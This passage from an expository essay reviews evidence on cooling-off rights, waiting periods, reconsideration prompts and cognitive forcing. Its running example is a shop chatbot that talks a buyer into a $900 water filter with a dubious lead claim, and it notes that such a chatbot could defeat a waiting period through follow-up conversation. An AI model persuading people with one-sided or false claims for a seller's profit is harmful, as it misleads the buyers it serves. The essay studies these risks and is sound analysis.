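which is positive as long as *q* is below *m*/(*m* + *c*). If the filter shop earns $300 on a sale and loses $100 on a cancellation, pressure pays until three-quarters of these customers cancel.

The relevant *q* is the share of buyers who would cancel if the seller did use pressure. Researchers cannot observe this share if sellers have already stopped using pressure, so a cancellation rate of 1% does not rule out deterrence. *q* can also be high. A company in Victoria that sold wealth-building courses at high-energy seminars told researchers that when it once drew attention to its money-back guarantee, about 70% of buyers asked for a refund. It then stopped promoting the guarantee. With the filter shop's figures, pressure would still be slightly profitable even at a 70% refund rate.

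Cancellations sometimes change how companies sell. A telecommunications firm in the same study had a cancellation rate of 20% while its staff used the cooling-off right to coax people into signing. After the firm told them to stop, the rate fell to 5%. Some older evidence also points to deterrence. Officials and consumer groups told the FTC that complaints had dropped sharply after their states introduced cooling-off laws. But a witness from Michigan, which already had such a law, reported that only 7 of 68 people who complained about door-to-door sales had tried to cancel within three days.

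Later evidence suggests that any deterrent effect is limited. In 1968, a lawyer for the direct-selling company Amway told senators that a right to cancel would destroy the industry. By 2010, 83% of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about costs said that the right had cost them nothing or very little, which gives them little reason to sell differently. WEstjustice's *Knock it off!* (2017) collects nineteen cases of harm from unsolicited selling in Victoria, where buyers had ten days to cancel. The cases show that the right did not end such harm, but nineteen selected cases cannot show how common the harm was or whether it would have been worse without the right.

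Counting cancellations cannot settle the matter, because contentment, inertia and deterrence all keep the number low. They do lead to different expectations about other things that researchers could measure:

| Why few buyers cancel | Regret before the deadline | Effect of a neutral reminder | Sales methods after the right is introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers are content | Rare | Few extra cancellations | Little change |
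| Buyers regret the purchase but do not act | Common | Many extra cancellations | Little change |
| Sellers have given up hard selling | Rare | Few extra cancellations | Less pressure, fewer bad deals |

The Victorian survey comes closest to measuring regret, and it suggests that inertia explains part of the low rate. Some buyers had doubts during the cooling-off period but did nothing, although many others began to doubt only after it ended. The Deakin experiment tested a reminder, but not on real purchases. To measure the effect on sales methods, researchers would need to compare similar places before and after only some of them introduced the right. One of the FTC's 1981 studies made a rough comparison of this kind for telephone sales. In states with a cooling-off law, 77% of buyers were very satisfied, compared with 70% elsewhere, but the samples were small. People in states without the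 right were also slightly more likely to believe they had it.

Online shops can test how much the effort of cancelling matters by comparing withdrawals for the same products before and after the EU's withdrawal button is introduced in June 2026. A sharp rise would mean that some earlier customers had kept things they did not want because sending a notice was too much trouble. If withdrawals barely change, effort was probably not the main obstacle. Buyers might be content, or they might not think about cancelling, in which case a button on a page they never revisit would not remind them.

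## Waiting periods before a decision takes effect

A waiting period avoids many of the obstacles that keep buyers from using a right to cancel, because the purchase doesn't take effect until the period ends. If the shop could not accept the order for the $900 filter until tomorrow, the woman would not yet own it and would have nothing to cancel.

A waiting period should therefore change more decisions than a right to cancel of the same length, though how many more depends on what happens when the wait ends. Inertia again favours the sale if the shop then dispatches the filter automatically, but works against it if she has to come back and order, as under opt-in confirmation. In the second case, a drop in sales would include people who forgot about the purchase as well as people who decided against it.

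Unlike a right to cancel, a waiting period also delays buyers who are sure about the purchase and will never regret it. But when an act can't be undone, a right to cancel is useless and a waiting period may still help.

### Time to think or a postponed reward

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) tested whether people choose differently after a wait. They recruited 122 people through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and paid them $20 for about three hours. Participants counted the zeros in tables of 150 digits, at roughly a minute per table.

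Each person had two one-hour work periods and decided how to split the tables between them. Doing all the work in the first period meant completing 40 tables, while leaving it all for the second meant completing 60, 50, 45 or 40, depending on the terms. Each person chose under all four sets of terms. Any time left over was free, but finishing early did not end the session sooner. Putting work off made the first hour easier but usually meant more work in total.

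The experiment had four groups, which differed in when people saw the terms, when they chose and when they worked:

| Group | Saw the terms | Chose | Worked in | Average tables put in the first work period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the start | At once | Hours 1 and 2 | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | At the start | An hour later | Hours 2 and 3 | 35.4 |
| Advance commitment | At the start | At once | Hours 2 and 3 | 31.6 |
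| Delay only | After an hour | At once | Hours 2 and 3 | 29.1 |

People who waited assigned 17% more tables to the first work period than people who chose immediately. They assigned all the work to that period in 73% of their choices, compared with 46% for the other group.

A sceptic could argue that this result has nothing to do with thinking, because the wait also moved the work an hour into the future, and people tend to be more patient about the future than about the present. Suppose someone treats a table due later as only 75% as bad as one due now. Offered 40 tables now or 50 in an hour, she puts them off, because the 50 count as only 37.5 (50 × 0.75). If she chooses an hour in advance, both options lie in the future. The 40 tables then count as 30 and the 50 as 37.5, so she prefers to do the 40.

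However, a waiting period does not fix her choice in advance. When the hour is up, the first work period is "now" again, and she puts the work off as before unless she made a plan during the wait and keeps to it. In the advance-commitment group such a plan was binding, so if planning explained the result, that group should have been at least as patient as the one that waited. Its average rose by only about a quarter as much. Getting used to waiting does not explain the result either, because the delay-only group sat through an idle hour without knowing the terms, and its choices did not differ significantly from those of the immediate group.

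Imas and colleagues conclude that people used the hour to think about the choice itself. They draw on a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in which people judge a later experience by imagining it, and give little weight to a vague picture. The weight is

*D* = 1/(1 + *n*),

where *n* is the noise in the person's forecast relative to how much such experiences usually vary. If *n* is 1/3, *D* is 0.75, and 50 later tables again count as 37.5. If an hour's thought cuts the noise to 1/9, *D* rises to 0.9. The 50 tables then count as 45, and doing 40 now becomes the better option. The person has become more patient without caring any more about the future than she did before.

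A second experiment, with 72 people in a laboratory, ruled out advice from friends or the internet as the cause. Research assistants monitored the participants, who could not use phones or talk to each other. The wait raised the average from 29.6 tables to 33.8. Right after choosing, everyone answered an unannounced set of reflection puzzles that included the bat-and-ball problem. On the three original puzzles, those who had waited averaged 2.00 correct answers and the others 1.97, so the wait had improved one decision without making people more reflective in general.

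This suggests that the filter buyer needs to know what she is deciding before the wait begins. If the shop reveals the price of the yearly cartridges only when she returns, she cannot spend the day thinking about it. The result also fits Meyer's finding that extra time hardly helps people solve the bat-and-ball problem. A day's wait might help her picture paying for cartridges every year, but it may not help her find an error she does not suspect.

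The third experiment took place at a grocery shop in Bukavu, Democratic Republic of Congo. Each of the 258 participants received a coupon for one bag of flour, and the coupon's value rose by one bag for every day they kept it, up to five. Some could use the coupon immediately, and others had to wait until the next day, when it was still worth one bag. Of those who could use it immediately, 25% took the single bag at the first opportunity, compared with 9% of those who had to wait.

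Part of this difference may come from convenience. Customers in the immediate group were already in the shop, while those in the waiting group had to come back whatever they chose. The wait also seems not to have brought people more flour overall. Among customers who passed up the first opportunity, those in the waiting group cashed in 0.73 days sooner on average, mostly for four bags, while more of the immediate group held out for five. Even if everyone in the immediate group who held out had collected five bags, the averages would have been about equal:

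- immediate group: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.0 bags
- waiting group: 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 4.27 ≈ 4.0 bags

If they collected fewer than five on average, the waiting group did slightly worse. So the wait prevented the hastiest choice, but the laboratory and online results are better evidence that waiting improves decisions.

All three experiments involved small stakes, and nobody was trying to persuade the participants of anything. Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait needs to be, whether people need a prompt to think, and whether the effect weakens with repeated use.

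### Handguns and passing anger

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studies laws that make buyers wait between buying a handgun and receiving it. Many American states have had such laws at some time, typically with a wait of two to seven days. The researchers reasoned that anger and suicidal impulses tend to pass, so someone who buys a gun because of one may no longer want to use it when the wait ends.

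They compared gun deaths across states and years from 1970 to 2014. Suppose the gun homicide rate fell by 20% in a state that introduced a wait and by 4% elsewhere over the same years. The ratio of 0.80 to 0.96 is about 0.83, so the estimated effect of the wait would be a 17% reduction. The full model is

log(*r*) = *α* + *λ* + *βW* + *γB* + *δX* + *ε*.

Here *r* is the death rate in a given state and year, *α* captures lasting differences between states, and *λ* captures changes that affect every state in the same year. *W* is 1 if the state had a waiting period and 0 otherwise, and *β* is the effect of the waiting period. *B* is the equivalent variable for background checks, *X* covers factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age, and *ε* is the unexplained variation.

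Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by an estimated 17% or so, or 36 fewer a year in an average state. The estimated reduction in gun suicides was 7% to 11%, depending on which other factors the model included.

States choose when to pass gun laws, and may do so when violence is already about to change. To reduce this problem, Luca and colleagues also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in February 1994 and required background checks and a five-day wait. The wait was new for 19 states, while the others already had one or used instant checks that made it unnecessary. It ended in November 1998, when a national instant-check system replaced it. In data from 1990 to 1998, the estimated reduction was again 17% for gun homicides, and it was 6% for gun suicides.

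Non-gun homicides did not change significantly, so there was no sign that would-be killers turned to other weapons. For suicide, some versions of the analysis suggested that people partly switched to other methods. The reduction in gun suicides did not hold up when the model included a separate long-term trend for each state, though the reduction in homicides did.

The homicide result depends partly on how researchers classify the states. Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook's earlier study of the Brady Act counted every state subject to the law as newly affected, though some already had waiting periods. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently, and with their classification the homicide effect is statistically significant even in the years Ludwig and Cook examined. They also acknowledge that policing, drug use and lead exposure may have changed differently from state to state, which no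 model of this kind can fully rule out.

A 17% reduction is also surprisingly large for a delay that lasts only a few days and doesn't affect people who already have a gun. Part of the effect may come from people who never complete the purchase and so have no gun in a later crisis either. Imas and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Christoph Koenig and David Schindler that is consistent with this. It found that gun purchases rose less after the Sandy Hook school shooting in places with waiting periods than elsewhere. They also cite a study from the same year by Griffin Edwards and colleagues, which found that mandatory waits reduced gun suicides. That supports the less certain of Luca and colleagues' two results.

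### A day's wait before buying crypto

In June 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced a 24-hour delay for first-time investors in cryptoassets such as bitcoin, which people buy on their phones. The FCA calls this a cooling-off period, but the delay comes before the purchase. The rule took effect that October, and firms could ask for extra time until January 2024. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, said that many people regretted a hasty decision to buy crypto, according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*.

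The waiting period starts when a customer who is new to a firm asks to see a "direct offer", meaning a promotion that includes a way to invest. The firm cannot show the offer for at least 24 hours. It must then let the customer choose whether to continue or leave, with both options equally prominent. The customer therefore has to decide a second time, as under opt-in confirmation.

The FCA's *Assessing firms' compliance with 'back end' cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) describes how a sample of firms applied the rule. All of them made customers wait at least 24 hours, but several offered no clear way to leave at the end, or made leaving less prominent than continuing. Some gave little or no explanation of the wait. Others let customers deposit money during it without explaining that there was a fee to withdraw it. That fee gives customers who have already deposited money a reason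 to go ahead.

The review examined what firms did, so it does not show how many customers left because of the wait. Even a count of customers who dropped out would be hard to interpret, because people abandon online sign-ups for many reasons and the same rules also introduced personalised risk warnings and a knowledge test. A better study would randomly assign new customers to wait an hour, a day or three days, show them all the same warnings, and later ask those who invested whether they regretted it. The trade body CryptoUK, in a statement carried by FF News, accepted the principle of a wait but asked for the evidence behind its length.

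The wait remains in force. Respondents to a later consultation complained that the marketing rules created too much friction for new customers, and some wanted exemptions for widely traded assets such as bitcoin. The FCA's *Crypto Regime* (June 2026) kept the restrictions, including the wait, for all the cryptoassets they cover except stablecoins issued in the UK, which are meant to hold a steady value. The wider regime starts on 25 October 2027, according to Travers Smith's *Come one, come all*.

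The FCA also decided not to give customers a right to cancel under that regime. Because coin prices change by the hour, such a right would let buyers keep their coins if the price rose and return them if it fell. A waiting period before the purchase avoids this problem.

### Decisions that people have already settled

All these waits are meant to keep people from acting on impulse. An impulse depends on a state such as anger or excitement, and it weakens when that state passes, even if the person learns nothing new. If someone has a settled intention that doesn't depend on their mood, a wait only delays them, and the delay can be harmful.

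Waiting periods for abortion show the harm that a delay can do. Utah required 72 hours between an information visit and the procedure. Women interviewed for *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access* often did not know about the rule until they phoned a clinic. One had become pregnant after being raped, and her symptoms made her relive the attack. She faced a wait of a couple of weeks instead of 72 hours because the clinic had no earlier appointment. She found a clinic in Nevada that could see her within 48 hours.

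Another woman drove five hours to Salt Lake City, although a clinic in her own state, Idaho, was two hours away. Idaho required more appointments, whereas in Utah she could have the information visit by video or phone. The burden of a wait therefore depends on its official length, how many trips it requires and how soon the next appointment is.

In *Experience obtaining legal abortion in Uruguay*, a survey of 207 abortion patients, 70% called the compulsory five-day wait unnecessary, although 94% broadly agreed with the country's abortion law. But the survey took place after the last of four required visits, so it would have missed women who changed their minds during the wait.

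Some people do value the time. *Perspectives on Abortion Services, the Pre‐Abortion Visit, and Telemedicine Abortion* reports interviews with women in Sweden who had waited because they needed a clinic appointment, not because of a compulsory reflection period. Several described nausea or distress during the wait, and one said she had needed the time to be sure. An optional delay would have given her that time without holding up the others, although people acting on impulse are unlikely to ask for one.

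A compulsory wait is easier to defend when many of the people it affects are acting on impulse and the delay does little harm to the rest. Waiting a day to buy a water filter is usually a small inconvenience, but it can prolong the buyer's exposure to lead if the tap water contains it.

The distinction between impulse and settled intention is less useful once an AI has influenced someone. Part of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions lasted a month, so a wish that a chatbot created could outlast a day's wait as easily as one the buyer has had for years. If she still wants the filter the next day, that suggests she is not acting on a mood, but it does not show that she would have wanted it without the chatbot.

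### Waiting while the chatbot is still there

The filter buyer can still be influenced while she waits, because the source of the influence is on her phone and the shop earns money if the influence lasts. In contrast, a gun dealer usually has nothing to do with the anger that a waiting period is meant to outlast, and does not try to revive it. Nobody urged the participants who counted zeros to put the work off, either.

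Even a little more contact with the chatbot could cancel the benefit of the wait. In the earlier example, where the chatbot raised her interest by 10 points, a day's wait removes 0.3 points if the effect fades steadily, or 1.8 points if 60% of it is transient. A follow-up conversation would only need to add that much back to make her as keen as she was when the wait began. She might start that conversation herself by asking the chatbot whether she is doing the right thing.

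The FCA's rule does not solve this problem, because it delays the direct offer but lets the firm keep supplying information during the 24 hours. In its review, the FCA treats a countdown as good practice if it does not pressure the customer. A chatbot that answered questions about bitcoin all day might comply with the wait and still defeat its purpose, although the general rules on fair promotion would apply to what it told the customer.

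To keep the wait free of influence, the shop could switch off its chatbot's sales advice about the filter until the next day, while still letting the customer ask about delivery or cancel. She could ask another company's chatbot instead, which might repeat the claim about lead, but might also correct it or suggest a test. A ban on all AI conversation could therefore remove useful help along with the sales pitch.

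Decisions vary more in whether they can be reversed. She can return a filter, but she cannot retrieve bitcoin sent to a fraudster or unsend a resignation letter that a chatbot encouraged her to write. A waiting period is more useful in those cases, if someone can impose it. A crypto exchange can delay an offer and a gun dealer can delay handing over a gun, but an email program will normally send the letter at once. If the conversation changed only what she believes about her water, there is no transaction to delay.

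## Whether thinking again corrects false beliefs

A shop can ask the woman to think again about whether her water contains lead, though it cannot suspend her belief for a day. Researchers have tested the effect of thinking again most directly with news headlines and social media posts. They know which headlines are false and can control how much thought people give to each one.

### A hurried answer and a free one

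In the two-response method, people answer the same question twice, first quickly and then without a time limit. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, applied it to political headlines from social media. Each participant judged 16 headlines, half true and half false. They had seven seconds for the first answer, about as long as it takes to read a headline, while also remembering a pattern of five dots to take up the working memory that deliberation needs. They then saw the headline again, without the dots or the time limit, and could change their answer. A comparison group answered only once, with no time limit. The main experiment had 1,012 participants, and a pre-test with politically neutral headlines had 623.

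Second thoughts made people less likely to accept false headlines but hardly changed their acceptance of true ones. Bago and colleagues estimated the effects in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that someone calls a headline accurate. Read in the usual way, their estimates imply these changes between the first answer and the second:

- false headlines: −0.38
- true headlines: −0.38 + 0.36 = −0.02

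A change of −0.38 cuts the odds of accepting a false headline by about a third (*e*^−0.38 ≈ 0.68). If 25% of people accepted it at first, about 19% would accept it after thinking again.

The improvement was about the same whether or not a headline suited the participant's politics. Thinking may even help people accept unwelcome facts. People who had to hurry and remember the dots rejected true headlines that went against their politics more often than people who could take their time.

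But the hurried answers still affected people's second answers. With neutral headlines, people who had first answered in a hurry remained worse than the comparison group at telling true from false. Their second answers closed only about three-fifths of the gap, which shrank from 0.61 to 0.23 in log-odds. The same happened with headlines that went against a participant's politics, but not with headlines that suited them. If this applies to chatbots, asking the buyer to think before she forms a view should work better than asking her afterwards.

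The experiment also first prevented people from thinking and then let them think. It therefore shows how much harm hurry and distraction do, which may be greater than the benefit of reminding someone who already had time to think. The filter buyer talked to the chatbot for ten minutes without having to remember any dots. She is more like the people who tried the bat-and-ball problem at their own pace, for whom extra time did little. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) found something similar when 100 people wrote short comments for an online discussion. More time to reflect mainly helped those who would otherwise have spent less than the optimal time.

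Many people answer correctly the first time, so a pause can help only those whose first answer is wrong. Participants who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that includes the bat-and-ball problem, were better at spotting false headlines even when hurried, although extra time increased their advantage. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had earlier used the two-response method on reasoning puzzles and found that people who ended with the right answer had often given it from the start.

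### When better reasoners disagree more

Thinking harder might make matters worse if people use it to defend what they already believe. Motivated reasoning means assessing evidence to serve some goal other than accuracy. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, explains why this can be in a person's interest. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but they can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. They gain more by agreeing with their group than by being right, and better reasoning helps them defend the group's position. Among the 1,750 American adults Kahan studied, those who scored highest on the Cognitive Reflection Test were the most prone to motivated reasoning.

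Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the idea with a table of results that is easy to misread. Suppose that among patients who used a new skin cream, 200 got better and 70 got worse, while among those who did not use it, 100 got better and 20 got worse. Then 74% of the people who used the cream improved (200/270), compared with 83% of those who did not (100/120). The cream can still seem to work because 200 is by far the largest number in the table.

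They showed 1,111 American adults data of this kind. Some saw numbers about a skin cream, and others saw numbers about crime in cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. Overall, 59% misread the table. With the skin cream, highly numerate people did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. With handguns, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it did not. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

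Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people did the full calculation only when they disliked the obvious reading of the data, and otherwise accepted that reading and made the same mistake as everyone else. A buyer who already wanted a filter might likewise accept the chatbot's claim about lead without checking it, however long the shop made her wait.

One reply is that Kahan and colleagues measured how well people reason but did not vary how much they reasoned. People who are good with numbers may also follow politics more closely, for example, which could explain the wider gap. Bago and colleagues did vary how much people reasoned, and found no sign that more reasoning increased partisan bias.

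The extra bias among numerate people has also proved hard to replicate. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, report that later studies confirmed people do worse on politically charged tables than on neutral ones. But only one of the studies they cite found more bias among numerate people. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists five studies that failed to find the effect, including one from 2023 that took account of criticisms of earlier replications.

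Another reply is that researchers may have mistaken prior beliefs for party loyalty. In a pilot study for *Reasoning about climate change*, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test disagreed more along party lines about the quality of arguments on climate change. That pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for each person's existing beliefs about the climate. The better reasoners judged arguments by how well they fitted those beliefs.

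People are often right to judge a claim by what they already know, because a surprising claim deserves more scrutiny than a familiar one. This becomes a problem once a chatbot has changed what they think they know. If the filter buyer now believes that her town's water contains lead, she may look harder for faults in a laboratory report that found none than in the next rumour about old pipes. Reasoning more carefully may make her do this more consistently.

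Gustafsson and colleagues also tested what reduces bias when people look at the evidence a second time. They replaced the handgun question with one about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Participants saw the same table twice. In the first experiment, with 974 people in the UK, instructions for doing the calculation accompanied the second showing and reduced the bias only slightly. In the second experiment, the table already included the percentages, and the bias fell substantially.

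This suggests that people accept an unwelcome answer more readily when they can see it than when they have to work it out. Showing the buyer her town's lead readings next to the legal limit should do more to correct her belief than asking her to consider the evidence carefully.

### Careful thought about a one-sided case

A false headline is easier to reject than an argument, because a headline comes with few reasons to believe it. A chatbot can give many reasons, and thinking about them may strengthen the false belief.

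The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes when thinking again should correct a false belief. People who are willing and able to think about a message take the "central route". They consider the arguments, and their attitude depends on whether their own thoughts in response are mostly favourable or unfavourable. People who lack the motivation or ability take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as whether the source seems to be an expert. Attitudes formed by the central route tend to last longer, resist later counterarguments better and predict behaviour better.

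In an experiment Petty and Cacioppo published in 1981, students heard a proposal to require an exam for graduation. The quality of the arguments mattered most when students thought the exam might apply to them, while the source's expertise mattered more when they thought it was ten years away.

The model therefore predicts that reflection will protect people against weak arguments and impressive presentation. If the chatbot persuaded the buyer with a confident tone and a laboratory logo, prompting her to think about the chatbot's reasons could reverse the effect. But if those reasons still seem sound to her after she examines them, the same prompt should leave her more convinced and harder to dissuade later.

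A "strong" argument in this model can be false. Petty and Cacioppo selected strong arguments by testing which ones produced mostly favourable thoughts when people considered them carefully. An argument based on a made-up measurement of lead can pass this test.

Nor does a misleading case need to contain anything false. Suppose the buyer starts with a 20% chance that she needs a filter, which is odds of 0.25. The chatbot makes three true points, each of which should double the odds, and leaves out three others, each of which should halve them. If she only half listens and takes in one point, the odds rise to 0.5, or a 33% chance. If she thinks all three through, the odds become

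0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,

which is a 67% chance. With the three missing points, she would be back at 20%. Better reasoning takes her further from the right answer because all the material she has to reason with points the same way.

This prediction comes from a general model of persuasion, and experiments on AI persuasion have not tested it directly. Part of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions lasted a month, but reflection may have played no part in that. A direct test would give everyone the same one-sided conversation, ask half of them to think it over, then present everyone with the opposing points and compare how many in each half kept the new belief.

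Until someone runs such a test, it seems safer to combine a prompt to reflect with something the chatbot did not say. The shop could ask the buyer what a plumber who sells no filters would tell her, though she may not know. A link to the council's lead tests would give her information from a source that does not profit from the sale.

### Asking people to reconsider before they post

Social media companies have tested much lighter interventions on far more people. In early 2021, Twitter tested a reconsideration prompt on users who were about to send an offensive reply. When they clicked "Reply", a box showed the text again and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send it unchanged, edit it or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports on the six-week experiment. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the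 research.

An algorithm detected the replies, and a random half of 219,052 users saw the prompt. Those users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the average of 6.20 in the other half. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt did not seem to discourage people from taking part.

Most people went ahead anyway. They sent 69% of the replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and found that only 37% had become less offensive. In 23% the user had changed nothing of substance, in 18% they had disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and 3% had become more offensive. Altogether, the prompt led people to cancel or soften about one reply in six:

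9% + (22% × 37%) ≈ 17%.

The effect also weakened with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of the replies that triggered their first prompt, and a smaller share each time they saw it again. Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing the prompt's wording or design from time to time. The prompt also kept people from writing some offensive replies in the first place. In the group that saw it, 4.3% fewer users wrote a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth.

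The prompt was meant for people who post in a "hot state" and regret it later. If it worked by preventing such posts, users should have deleted fewer tweets afterwards, but deletions did not fall. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the test was unlikely to detect a fall. The prompt prevented about 0.4 offensive replies per user, while users deleted about 18 tweets each. Even if users would otherwise have deleted all of those replies, deletions would have fallen by only about one standard error of the comparison (0.41).

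Accuracy prompts are more directly relevant to false beliefs. They draw attention to whether news is true, for instance by asking people to rate the accuracy of one headline before they decide what to share. In a field experiment that Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2021, Twitter users who had been sharing low-quality news shared higher-quality news after receiving such prompts.

Researchers then disagreed about whether the prompts work on American conservatives. Martel, Rathje and colleagues, a team that included people from both sides, pooled data from 21 experiments with 27,828 participants in total. They measured sharing discernment, which is how much more willing people are to share true news than false news. The prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis, but the size of the effect depended on party when the prompts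 asked people to evaluate a single headline.

*Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* also found the effect in a more realistic setting, where the prompts improved the news people shared without affecting how they shared other posts. It is less clear how well the prompts work on people who share news out of habit. Clearer Thinking's *Report #12* found many problems in a 2023 study of this question.

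These prompts change what people share, which is different from changing what they believe. Someone may share a headline because it is funny or supports their side, without considering whether it is true. A prompt to consider its accuracy can help if they already know enough to recognise it as false. Likewise, someone who rereads an insult can see that it is insulting. Neither kind of prompt would much help the filter buyer, who sincerely believes the claim about lead.

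### Delay, message and exit

A step that interrupts people can influence them in at least three ways. It delays them, it tells them something, and it may offer an easy way to back out. Twitter tested only one version of its prompt against no prompt, so its experiment cannot show which part worked.

| Step | Delay | Message | Easy way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's prompt | No fixed delay | Asks the user to review the reply | Buttons to edit or delete it |
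| Accuracy prompt | No fixed delay | Draws attention to whether news is true | None |
| one sec | 6 seconds by default | Encourages the user to deliberate | Button to close the app |

People install the smartphone app one sec to stop themselves from opening other apps, mostly social media, without thinking. When a user taps Instagram, for example, one sec shows a short animation, such as a breathing exercise, and then lets them continue to Instagram or close it. In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) analysed records from 1,039 people who had used one sec for 13.4 weeks on average.

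Over time, these people tried to open the apps less often, but were more likely to continue when they did. Haliburton and colleagues conclude that their use had become more intentional. That may be right, but people who had merely got used to the animation would also continue more often, as Twitter users did with its prompt. Use also seemed to rise when people took a break from one sec and fall again when they returned, which suggests that the reduction depended on the interruption. The researchers, one of whom develops the app, recruited through a banner inside it, so they could not reach anyone who had already deleted it.

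David Grüning led an earlier study that separated the effects of the three parts. In its first stage, 280 people used one sec for six weeks. When one sec interrupted them, they closed the app they were opening 36% of the time, and by the end they also tried to open it 37% less often than in the first week. Together, these changes reduced actual openings by 57%. In an online experiment, 500 people then saw different combinations of the three parts before watching social media videos. The option to dismiss the video reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced viewing, but the message encouraging people to deliberate did not.

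The contrast with accuracy prompts, which consist of little but a message, may arise because those prompts draw attention to something people had overlooked. A request to think over watching a video gives people little new to consider, since they already know they are about to watch it. This explanation is untested, and the studies also measured different outcomes, viewing in one and sharing in the others.

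If an easy exit matters more than a message, how a waiting period ends may matter as much as how long it lasts. The Financial Conduct Authority's review of crypto firms found that several gave customers no clear way to leave after the 24-hour wait. Those firms may have removed the part of the safeguard that would have changed the most decisions.

A prominent exit can also change what people do without making them reflect. If the shop put a large "Empty my basket" button next to "Pay", some customers, including some who needed a filter, might press it simply because it was there. A drop in sales would then not show that customers had reconsidered the purchase. An experimenter could rule out the button's effect by giving every customer the same two buttons and varying only the wait and the message.

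The people who used one sec had also decided in advance to use their phones less. An easy way to back out is less useful to the filter buyer, who does not want to back out.

### Corrected beliefs without lasting skill

A chatbot can also help people think again, and it can supply facts that a simple prompt to reconsider leaves out. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. This agrees with Gustafsson and colleagues' result that encouraging people to look again is not enough.

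Rani and colleagues asked whether people learn to spot false news from these conversations. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged news headlines with pictures, discussed each one with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and then judged it again. The chatbot could search the web and argued with anyone who was wrong. At the end of each session, participants judged new items without help.

Conversations with the chatbot raised people's accuracy in judging news by 21 percentage points on average. When people started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But they did not get better at judging news on their own. At the start of the last session, before talking to the chatbot, they were 6.8 points less accurate than four weeks earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant.

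Immediately after people used the chatbot, their accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes. Rani and colleagues suspect that dependence on the chatbot or mental tiredness was partly responsible. Every participant used the chatbot, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of three 40-minute sessions of judging headlines. The decline at the start of sessions was smaller and uncertain, which suggests that people recovered between sessions.

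Thinking again improved one judgement but not the next, which was also true of the hour's wait that Imas and colleagues tested. If a chatbot talked the filter buyer out of her belief about lead, she might still be just as easy to convince that she needs a water softener.

What people learn may depend on how the chatbot helps. People whose chatbot often asked guiding questions were better at spotting fakes on their own before each conversation (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start were worse (−0.31). Guiding questions were also associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversations. Perhaps people learn more from guiding questions but correct fewer of their mistakes at the time. But the researchers checked about twenty features of the conversations, so some correlations would appear by chance, and people who were already good at spotting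 fakes may have drawn more questions from the chatbot.

The study also could not show what happens when the chatbot is wrong, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it misjudged. Participants who changed their minds were therefore nearly always right to do so. If the chatbot had argued for wrong answers, the same readiness to follow it would have made them less accurate.

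## Making people think before they accept AI advice

People who readily follow a chatbot's advice do well only when the advice is right. Cognitive forcing, which makes people reason for themselves first, is meant to protect them when it is wrong.

### From the clinic to the screen

The idea of a cognitive forcing function comes from medicine, where wrong diagnoses often result from bias or from combining information badly, even when the doctor has the necessary knowledge. Doctors can learn about common biases, but they then have to remember the lesson at the right moment. A cognitive forcing function interrupts the decision, for example with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a rule that the doctor must explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases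 did.

They suspected that AI advice creates a similar problem. People form a general impression of how good the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the advice, instead of examining each recommendation. Explanations may not help, because people can treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

To test forcing, they asked 199 people on Mechanical Turk to make meals lower in carbohydrates. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended both. In a quarter of the questions, it wrongly recommended replacing an ingredient with little carbohydrate.

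Some participants had no AI help, and others saw the advice and an explanation at once. The three forcing designs worked differently:

- Deciding first: participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Waiting: a message told participants for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, which gave them time to form a guess.
- Seeing on request: the advice stayed hidden until participants clicked a button.

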